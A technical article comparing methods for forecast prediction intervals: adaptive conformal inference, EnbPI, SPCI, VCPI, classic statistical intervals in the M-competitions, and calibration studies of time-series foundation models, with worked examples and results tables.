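$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

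Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a 90% target and $\gamma = 0.05$, the first four days might look like this:

| Day | $\alpha_t$ | Interval used | Outcome | $\alpha_{t+1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | outside | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 94.5% | inside | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94% | outside | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% | inside | 0.020 |

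Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005, so it takes nine successes to cancel one miss. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the rule gives an infinite interval, which can't miss. If it rises above one, the rule gives an empty interval, which must miss. As a result, $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ forecasts then shows that the share of misses must be close to the target:

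$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma\,T}$$

The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent chose to defeat the forecaster, but it can be loose until there have been many forecasts. With a 90% target and $\gamma = 0.005$, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, it allows a gap between actual and target coverage of 18 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 1.8 points after 10,000.

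The guarantee also applies only to average coverage over time, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the guarantee for exchangeable data. Mixing absurdly wide intervals with absurdly narrow ones would also satisfy it.

In practice the rule can work much better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès used it to forecast the volatility of individual stocks with a standard financial model, and measured coverage over moving two-year windows. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, intervals without the adjustment failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the coverage of the adaptive intervals varied no more than expected by chance. The adaptive rule performed well on all 12 stocks they examined. They presented four of these, chosen because the unadjusted method clearly failed on them.

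With a larger step size, the intervals adjust faster but their widths are less stable. With $\gamma = 0.05$, three misses in a row from the starting point would lower $\alpha_t$ to −0.035, and the rule would give infinite intervals for the next seven days.

In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) worked out when such instability is unavoidable. Perfect 90% intervals miss an average of 1,000 times in 10,000 independent forecasts, with a standard deviation of 30. A rule that must keep the count much closer to 1,000 has to compensate for luck by making some intervals too wide and others too narrow. They proved that a long-run guarantee need not make errors accumulate faster if the permitted gap between the actual and target miss rates shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. The gap in Gibbs and Candès's bound shrinks like $1/T$, so their rule makes some intervals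 too wide and others too narrow even when the data are exchangeable. Gui and colleagues' alternative uses ordinary split conformal intervals and overrides them only when the long-run count is about to leave its permitted range.

### EnbPI: an error term of unknown shape

Xu and Xie (2020), in *Conformal prediction for time series*, take a different approach, called ensemble batch prediction intervals or EnbPI:

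1. Train 20 to 50 networks, each on a different resample of the training data.
2. For each training observation, average the forecasts of only those networks that did not train on it, and record the error.
3. Forecast the next value with the whole ensemble. Add a lower and an upper quantile of the recorded errors to get the interval, choosing the pair that makes it shortest.
4. As outcomes arrive, replace the oldest errors with the newest. The networks stay the same.

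EnbPI does not require holding data back from training. Xu and Xie prove that its coverage approaches the stated level for each input as the data grow. The impossibility result shows that such a guarantee needs assumptions. Xu and Xie assume that $y_t = f(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$, that the errors are independent draws from one distribution (or at least stationary, with dependence that fades quickly), and that the ensemble converges to the true $f$. EnbPI therefore has an error model, although it does not specify the shape of the error distribution.

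The bound on the coverage gap is also very loose. Even if the ensemble has found $f$ exactly, the gap can be as large as

$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(16T)}{T}}$$

where $T$ is the number of training observations. At $T = 1{,}000$ this is 1.18, or 118 percentage points, so the bound says nothing. At $T = 100{,}000$ it is still 14 points. Xu and Xie call it a worst-case analysis and rely on experiments to show that small samples can be enough.

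One of these experiments forecast hourly solar radiation in Atlanta with a 90% target. The table compares EnbPI with the adaptive rule when both used only past radiation as input. For each method, Xu and Xie report the forecasting model that gave the shortest intervals.

| Share of the year used for training | EnbPI coverage | EnbPI width | Adaptive coverage | Adaptive width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
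| 10% | 89.3% | 205 | 82.8% | 179 |
| 19% | 89.7% | 215 | 89.1% | 222 |
| 28% | 90.5% | 227 | 90.9% | 212 |

EnbPI was clearly better with little training data, probably in part because the adaptive method had to set a quarter of it aside for calibration. With more data, the adaptive intervals had the same coverage and were 7% narrower.

In a related test, EnbPI's coverage was worse around the summer, which Xu and Xie attribute to an unknown change in $f$. *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) notes more generally that EnbPI trains its networks only once, so their forecasts eventually go out of date if the series changes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) adds that the interval has the same width for volatile and stable inputs.

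Xu and Xie's later method, SPCI, addresses the fixed width by predicting the next error's quantiles from recent errors. In the paper that introduces it, *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022), they concede that EnbPI's guarantee requires strong assumptions.

### Two tests from 2026

Sabashvili compared these methods on more than 3,000 monthly sales series, forecasting 12 months ahead and aiming for 90% coverage. Split conformal prediction with a separate margin for each month ahead reached the target, as did the adaptive rule. EnbPI and SPCI fell short. The point forecasts came from ARIMA, a standard statistical model, so the results may not carry over to neural networks.

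The study also used the Winkler score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside it. With a 90% target, missing by one unit adds as much to the score as 20 units of extra width. Split conformal prediction had the best score, but ARIMA's ordinary intervals, which assume normal errors, came second, ahead of the adaptive rule. Dropping the error model therefore helped only modestly where a reasonable one already existed.

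Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, examined whether observations that fall outside prediction intervals cluster in time. They tested three forecasting foundation models with a target coverage of 80%. On daily bike rentals in Washington, the models' own intervals covered about 80% of observations overall, but less than 60% in some periods.

Their remedy, VCPI, is an explicit error model. It divides each forecast error by the spread that the network predicted and models the size of the result, $s_t$, with a formula from finance called GARCH:

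$$s_t^2 = \omega + a\,e_{t-1}^2 + b\,s_{t-1}^2$$

where $e_{t-1}$ is the last scaled error and $\omega$, $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to past errors. With $\omega = 0.1$, $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.7$ and a previous $s$ of 1, an error five times the predicted spread makes the next interval 2.4 times as wide. Gibbs and Candès's rule makes the same adjustment to $\alpha_t$ whether the outcome misses the interval by a hair or by a mile.

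The next table shows results for Google's TimesFM 2.5 forecasting electricity demand in New York State one to four steps ahead. The local gap is the typical difference between 80% and the coverage over 100 consecutive forecasts. Quantile tracking, a variant of the adaptive rule, moves the margin itself up or down after each outcome.

| Method | Average coverage | Local gap (points) | Median width |
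|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM's own intervals | 72.1% | 10.3 | 49,137 |
| Adaptive rule | 78.9% | 16.1 | 73,913 |
| Quantile tracking | 79.1% | 12.6 | 71,545 |
| EnbPI | 77.0% | 17.1 | 72,233 |
| SPCI | 76.5% | 13.6 | 67,414 |
| VCPI | 79.1% | 4.8 | 58,603 |

All four conformal methods improved average coverage but widened the local gap. VCPI matched the best average coverage with intervals at least 13% narrower, and its local gap was close to the minimum. Even perfect intervals with independent misses would have a gap of 4 points by chance.

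VCPI's developers obtained these results on only four series. The method also depends on the GARCH formula being roughly right. Its advantage shrank with a 95% target and longer horizons, and the adaptive rule became competitive on Colorado River flow.

### What does the guarantee tell a forecaster?

Conformal prediction requires very little beyond exchangeability, although Candès goes too far when he writes in his slides that "Predictive inference is possible under no assumptions!" Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds in small samples and for a model that fits extremely badly. They see this as the method's main appeal, because modern machine learning models are so hard to analyse. This generality need not make the intervals much wider. Barber and colleagues cite a proof that, in some settings, split conformal intervals become as narrow as the best possible ones as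 the data grow.

The argument against is that coverage measures how often a procedure fails, without describing the process behind the data. The courier firm's margin of 14 minutes could reflect traffic, bad weather or a poor neural network, and the interval would be the same. Wikle and Zammit-Mangion wanted estimates that separate such sources of error, and a conformal interval can't separate them.

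A method that only calibrates intervals on held-out errors can't generate sample paths, so a utility that needs an interval for the day's total would have to collect held-out errors for daily totals and calibrate again. A stochastic model could give both hourly and daily intervals from the same simulated futures. But its intervals and their stated 95% coverage are only as reliable as its assumptions, and if those are false, using the model can be worse than having no error model.

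Forecasters can combine a stochastic model, which sets the interval's shape, with held-out errors, which correct its width. Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, did this with dropout, ensembles and quantile networks on six collections of real series, aiming for 90% coverage. They evaluated the intervals for one solar power series using a version of the Winkler score with an extra penalty for low coverage, where lower is better. A constant margin around the quantile network's forecasts scored 0.36. Intervals calibrated using the network's full set of quantiles scored 0.22, partly because they could narrow when there was no sun.

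The combination still fails when the future stops resembling the held-out data. On pedestrian counts, where the test period included the COVID-19 pandemic, coverage varied widely and the scores were among the worst. Schweizer and colleagues also trained and calibrated networks on a simple artificial wave, then added new patterns to the test data. None of the quantile network's calibrated intervals reached acceptable coverage. Dropout did better with scores that used its spread, because the spread increased where the network predicted poorly. In this test, the held-out errors contained no information about the new patterns, so any useful warning had to come from the network.

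## Which intervals hold up on new data?

Conformal intervals lose their coverage when the future stops resembling the held-out data. Intervals from statistical models have this weakness and others, even though these models include the error term that deterministic networks lack. Coverage therefore has to be checked on new data even when an interval is model-based. The 95% intervals from statistical models usually contain fewer than 95% of outcomes.

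### How often statistical intervals miss

The M-Competitions are contests that compare forecasting methods on the same collection of real series. In 1987, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues checked prediction intervals on 1,001 series from one of these contests. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* reports that the share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical value on the data used to fit the models, but much higher on the data being forecast. This was true for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

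In later tests, exponential smoothing's prediction intervals contained fewer outcomes than their nominal levels. Hyndman writes in Hyndsight that a paper he published in 2002 found that the actual coverage of nominal 95% intervals ranged from 71% to 87%. On the M3 competition's 3,003 series, freerangestats.info's *Forecast Combination* (2016) found that 80% intervals contained 75% of outcomes and 95% intervals contained 90%.

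The next table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals on the 100,000 series of the M4 competition, calculated from the gaps Zhu and colleagues report. Both methods automatically choose a model for each series.

| Method | Yearly series | Quarterly | Monthly | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 84.1% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 90.7% |
| ARIMA | 72.4% | 86.9% | 90.9% | 85.8% |

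Coverage was worst for the yearly series. They are often short, which makes it harder to choose a model, and a lot can change between one yearly observation and the next.

### The interval assumes the model is right

Hyndman's list of what intervals leave out includes estimated parameters, the choice of model and changes in the process. Chatfield names these too and adds two other reasons why intervals are too narrow. First, the errors may be skewed, or extreme errors may be more common than under a normal distribution. Second, the model may use inputs that have to be forecast, such as next week's temperature in a model of electricity demand.

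Choosing the wrong model is especially hard to allow for, because forecasters usually try several models, keep the one that fits best, and then calculate the interval as if they had known all along that it was right.

Suppose, for example, that a forecaster has 20 observations of pure noise and ten unrelated inputs, and keeps the input that best explains the data. By luck alone, that input will typically appear to explain about 17% of the variance. The residuals are then about 9% smaller than the true noise, while future errors are about 8% larger, because the useless input adds its own variation to each forecast. A nominal 95% interval based on these residuals contains only about 90% of outcomes, even though the process has not changed and the errors are normally distributed.

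Two models can also fit past data about equally well but give very different prediction intervals. Chatfield (1993), in *Calculating Interval Forecasts*, uses such a case to argue for the "overriding importance" of choosing the model carefully. One model assumed that the series tends to return to a stable average, and the other let it wander. The second model gave much wider intervals. These were more realistic, since the series rose sharply towards the end and the point forecasts were poor.

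The difference grows with the horizon. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 10, and a forecaster can't tell whether 100% or 90% of each observation's distance from the average carries over to the next. Ten steps ahead, the forecast standard deviation is 31.6 if 100% carries over and 21.5 if 90% does. If the true figure is 100%, the 95% interval based on 90% contains only 82% of outcomes. At 50 steps, the standard deviations are 70.7 and 22.9.

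A forecaster could widen every interval to compensate, but Chatfield warns that 95% intervals can then become too wide to be useful. The economist Clive Granger suggested giving 50% intervals, since they are less sensitive to outliers and wrong assumptions. Chatfield preferred 90% or perhaps 80%, along with a plain statement that the interval assumes the future will be like the past. Intervals that experts give by judgment are generally too narrow as well.

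### Right coverage, useless width

A forecast can also have the right coverage while containing almost no information. Suppose a shop's weekly sales fell between 400 and 1,600 units in 90% of past weeks. If sales keep the same distribution, giving that range every week achieves 90% coverage. The table compares this fixed range with a hypothetical network whose nominal 90% intervals are too narrow. The interval score, also called the Winkler score, is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which sales fall outside it. Lower scores are better.

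| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average size of a miss | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same range every week | 90% | 1,200 | 50 | 1,300 |
| Network | 84% | 300 | 40 | 428 |

The fixed range has better coverage than the network's intervals but is much wider. The network's intervals cover less than their stated 90%, but this is easier to correct than the fixed range's width. If adding 50 units on each side raised their coverage to 90%, they would still be a third as wide as the fixed range.

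In Zhu and colleagues' results on the M4 series, DeepTCN, a neural network trained to output quantiles, came within 0.8 percentage points of its 95% coverage target, while exponential smoothing fell 4.3 points short. But DeepTCN's interval score, scaled to make different series comparable, was worse, at 34.0 against 18.3 for exponential smoothing. Since DeepTCN's coverage was nearly correct, the higher score means that its intervals were much wider, its misses were much larger, or both.

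The ranking also depends on the data. DeepAR, the network that generates sample paths, did even worse on M4, with a score of 38.4 and coverage of only about 74%. On 862 hourly series of road traffic, which have longer histories and strong daily patterns, DeepAR scored 10.0, much better than exponential smoothing's 27.2. Zhu and colleagues' method had the best score and coverage on M4 overall, but both networks beat its score on the traffic data.

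### Competitions and side-by-side tests

The organizers of the 2018 M4 competition asked for 95% intervals as well as point forecasts. According to *The M4 Competition* (2018), the two most accurate methods also achieved "an amazing success" in getting these intervals right. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid of statistical and machine learning techniques. The runner-up combined seven statistical methods and one machine learning method, with weights learned from errors on held-out data.

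In INSEAD's *Decision makers should rely on hybrid forecasting models*, Makridakis and Smyl write that the competition's two successful methods were the first they knew of to specify 95% intervals correctly. Smyl had entered one of them, but the competition scored it on data that entrants hadn't seen. Both methods combined several approaches, which Chatfield also recommended for forecasters unsure of their model, but the result doesn't establish that combining approaches made the intervals correct. None of the six pure machine learning entries matched the accuracy of a simple combination of statistical methods.

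That ranking did not hold in the next competition, M5, where statistical methods did worse than machine learning methods, especially neural networks and gradient boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. *The M5 uncertainty competition* reports that teams had to forecast nine quantiles of future sales for each of 42,840 Walmart series, from single products up to totals. These quantiles give the median and the 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals. The competition ranked entries by a version of the pinball loss, so a high rank does not prove that a team's 99% intervals contained 99% of sales.

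Competition entries differ in many ways at once, so they can't isolate the effect of the interval method. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, ran a more controlled comparison. They used ten datasets with between 135 and 52,397 examples, and gave all their neural networks one hidden layer of 64 units. The target was 90% coverage, and they repeated each test on 50 random splits of the data. They compared four families:

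- Bayesian methods, represented by Gaussian processes
- ensembles, including dropout and deep ensembles
- a network trained to output quantiles
- conformal prediction, both on its own and as a correction to the other methods

Without the conformal correction, coverage varied widely between datasets, and intervals were sometimes too narrow and sometimes too wide. The methods based on a probability model did best before the correction, which gives some support to model-based intervals. After the correction, the coverage of every method was close to 90%, as the conformal guarantee suggests for randomly split data.

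No method consistently gave the narrowest intervals. Correcting a method that already had roughly the right coverage often widened its intervals, because the correction took half of the training data. Reserving a quarter of the data for calibration instead of half made the intervals 7% narrower on average, with no significant change in coverage. Calibrating on the training data itself made coverage fall sharply for some models.

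On two datasets with extremely skewed outcomes, deep ensembles and a dropout network that also learned a variance gave intervals about a hundred times as wide as those of other models. Removing the noise term from the variance fixed the width but made coverage far too low. Dewolf and colleagues suggest that the wide intervals may have been partly reasonable, since a model trained on only a few extreme outcomes has little data from which to predict others. A conformal interval can exclude such outcomes as long as they make up less than 10% of the data.

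They also compared the intervals with a single range that ignores the inputs, like the shop's fixed range. On a dataset about school students, the models barely improved on it. If the inputs do little to help predict the outcome, no method can produce intervals much narrower than the fixed range.

All of these tests treated examples as interchangeable, and none used time series as such. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the same methods would rank if the data changed over time.

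### Are foundation models calibrated?

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five time-series foundation models on six datasets, including blood glucose, daily crime and monthly patent numbers. They compared the models with ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS, both fitted to each dataset.

The main measure is calibration error, averaged over nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9. For example, if 84% of outcomes fall below the predicted 0.9-quantile, the error at that level is 6 percentage points. The foundation models' average error was close to or below 5 points on every dataset except patents, and generally lower than that of the two baselines. The foundation models were not consistently too confident or too cautious.

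ARIMA's intervals, however, were consistently too wide, which seems to contradict the M4 results. This may be because Adler and colleagues averaged over 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals, while the M4 figures are for 95% intervals. If extreme errors are common, a normal distribution with the right variance gives intervals that are too wide at lower coverage levels and too narrow at very high ones. For example, if errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a normal 80% interval contains 89% of outcomes and a normal 99% interval only 98%. The datasets also differ, so this can't be the whole explanation. When Adler and colleagues gave the foundation models an output layer with a normal distribution, those intervals were also too wide.

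A larger test from November 2026 is less favourable. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) covers 14 models on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval, and the table shows six of the models. The pooled error combines all steps of a forecast before comparing stated and actual frequencies, as Adler and colleagues did. The next two columns give the average and the largest of the errors at individual steps.

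| Model | Pooled error (points) | Average over steps | Worst step | Change in pooled error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 15.8 | −12% |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 14.9 | −16% |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 16.5 | −40% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 17.1 | −51% |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 19.4 | −62% |
| Sundial-Base | 14.7 | 16.8 | 24.1 | −58% |

The pooled errors of the better models are close to Adler and colleagues' 5 points, so the two studies' results for these models are broadly consistent. Most of the difference arises because errors are larger when each step is measured separately. Some of that increase is noise, since each step has fewer outcomes, but significance tests found real differences between steps for most combinations of model and dataset.

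Sundial had by far the largest error. Its 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes, which makes them far too narrow to use as they are. Sundial generates sample paths, and some weather ensembles of the same general kind have too much spread, so being able to simulate futures doesn't guarantee that the simulated spread is right.

Results can look better in a developer's own test. *t0* (2026), which introduces another foundation model, reports that two of the model's intervals contained 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points fewer outcomes than stated. Exactly half of the outcomes fell below its median forecast. These figures are also pooled, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

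### What average coverage hides

Coverage errors at short and long horizons often cancel when averaged. Suppose 98% of outcomes fall below a model's 0.9-quantile one step ahead, but only 82% do so 24 steps ahead. The average is 90%, which matches the target, yet a user who orders stock up to the 24-step quantile would run short 18% of the time instead of the expected 10%.

Adler and colleagues tested models that forecast far ahead by feeding their own predictions back in, and found that all of them were overconfident at long range. When a model worked in blocks of 16 or 32 steps and carried forward a separate forecast for each quantile, the coverage of its intervals was often at least 15 percentage points below the stated level, averaged over the four interval levels. Using longer blocks or carrying forward random sample paths reduced the problem. Models that could forecast the whole period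 at once tended to be better calibrated.

Coverage can also depend on what the model predicts. In the November 2026 study, when a small version of Moirai predicted a peak in hourly air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1-quantile, instead of 10%. When a small version of Chronos-T5 predicted road congestion, 29% of speeds were above its 0.9-quantile, also instead of 10%. Both models exaggerated the extremes, but their errors at high and low predictions cancelled in the average, so Moirai looked well calibrated overall.

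Recalibration corrects only part of this. The most common method in the study, isotonic recalibration, uses earlier forecasts to relabel the quantiles. If only 90% of past outcomes fell below the model's 0.95-quantile, the user treats it as the 0.9-quantile from then on. On one daily Seattle traffic dataset, this raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. Across all the models, it reduced the pooled error by 37% but the average error over separate steps by only 19%.

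The relabelling can't do more because it changes every forecast in the same way. In the example with 98% and 82%, raising the quantile helps the distant forecast but makes the near one even more cautious, and lowering it does the reverse. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves that no such relabelling can reduce the average error over steps to less than half of the error that pooling hides. Here pooling hides 8 points, so at least 4 remain. A separate correction for each step could remove this error, but it needs more data and would leave the errors at pollution peaks.

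One advantage of foundation models is that they don't need training on the user's series, so more of its history can be used for calibration. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes work that uses them with conformal prediction.

Failures on rare events are even harder to see in overall coverage. Suppose a river floods on 1% of days, and a model's 95% intervals miss every flood. If they also miss 4% of ordinary days, overall coverage is about 95%. Three years of data would contain only about 11 flood days, and several of them might belong to the same flood, so an estimate of coverage on flood days alone would be imprecise.

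Many tests don't cover the extreme quantiles. Both foundation model studies measured calibration mainly between the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles, which is enough to check an 80% interval but not a 95% one. Cho and Matteson could not include the models' own intervals in their 95% comparison because the three models they tested provide no quantiles outside that range. The heavy-tailed example above shows why good results at 80% don't imply good results at 95%.

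An interval with correct coverage can still have its limits in the wrong places. If 9% of outcomes fall below a 90% interval and 1% above it, the interval still contains 90% of outcomes. But a shop that stocks up to the upper limit, expecting to run short one week in 20, would run short only one week in 100 and pay for the extra stock. *t0* therefore reports coverage for each quantile as well as for each interval.

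### When the future differs from the past

All of these results rest on the assumption that the test data resemble the data a user will meet later. For classifiers, the best-known study of what happens when the data change is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), by Yaniv Ovadia, Jasper Snoek and colleagues. They found that calibration got worse as the test data became less like the training data. Recalibrating on held-out data from the original source did not prevent this, but ensembles stayed comparatively well calibrated. Adler and colleagues cite the study and describe changing data as an important question that their own tests do not answer.

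The November 2026 study gives a rough measure of how much ordinary change over time matters for forecasts. Recalibrating on the earliest 20% of forecasts and testing on the later ones reduced the pooled error by 37%, compared with 67% when the calibration forecasts came from random dates across the whole period. Forecasters can't calibrate on future dates, so the 37% figure is the relevant one. Random splits, such as those in Dewolf and colleagues' comparison, are likely to make any calibrated interval look better than it would in use.

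Adaptive methods can respond to gradual change because it shows up in recent errors, but a sudden change doesn't show up in them beforehand. Suppose two towns have identical records of water demand up to today, and a large factory will open in one of them tomorrow. Any method that uses only these records must give both towns the same interval, however good the network or long the simulation. An interval narrow enough to be useful in the town without the factory will miss demand in the other. Chatfield concludes that no method of computing intervals is likely to succeed after a sudden change in the underlying structure.

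A forecaster could add a probability for such a change, but that probability is hard to estimate from past data. Even if the chance of a structural break were 10% every year, thirty years without one would still happen about 4% of the time. If a break always puts the outcome outside the interval, a yearly chance of 10% lowers the coverage of a 95% interval to about 86%, and a chance of 1% lowers it to about 94%. To choose between these probabilities, the forecaster needs knowledge from outside the series, such as whether anyone has applied for permission to build a factory.
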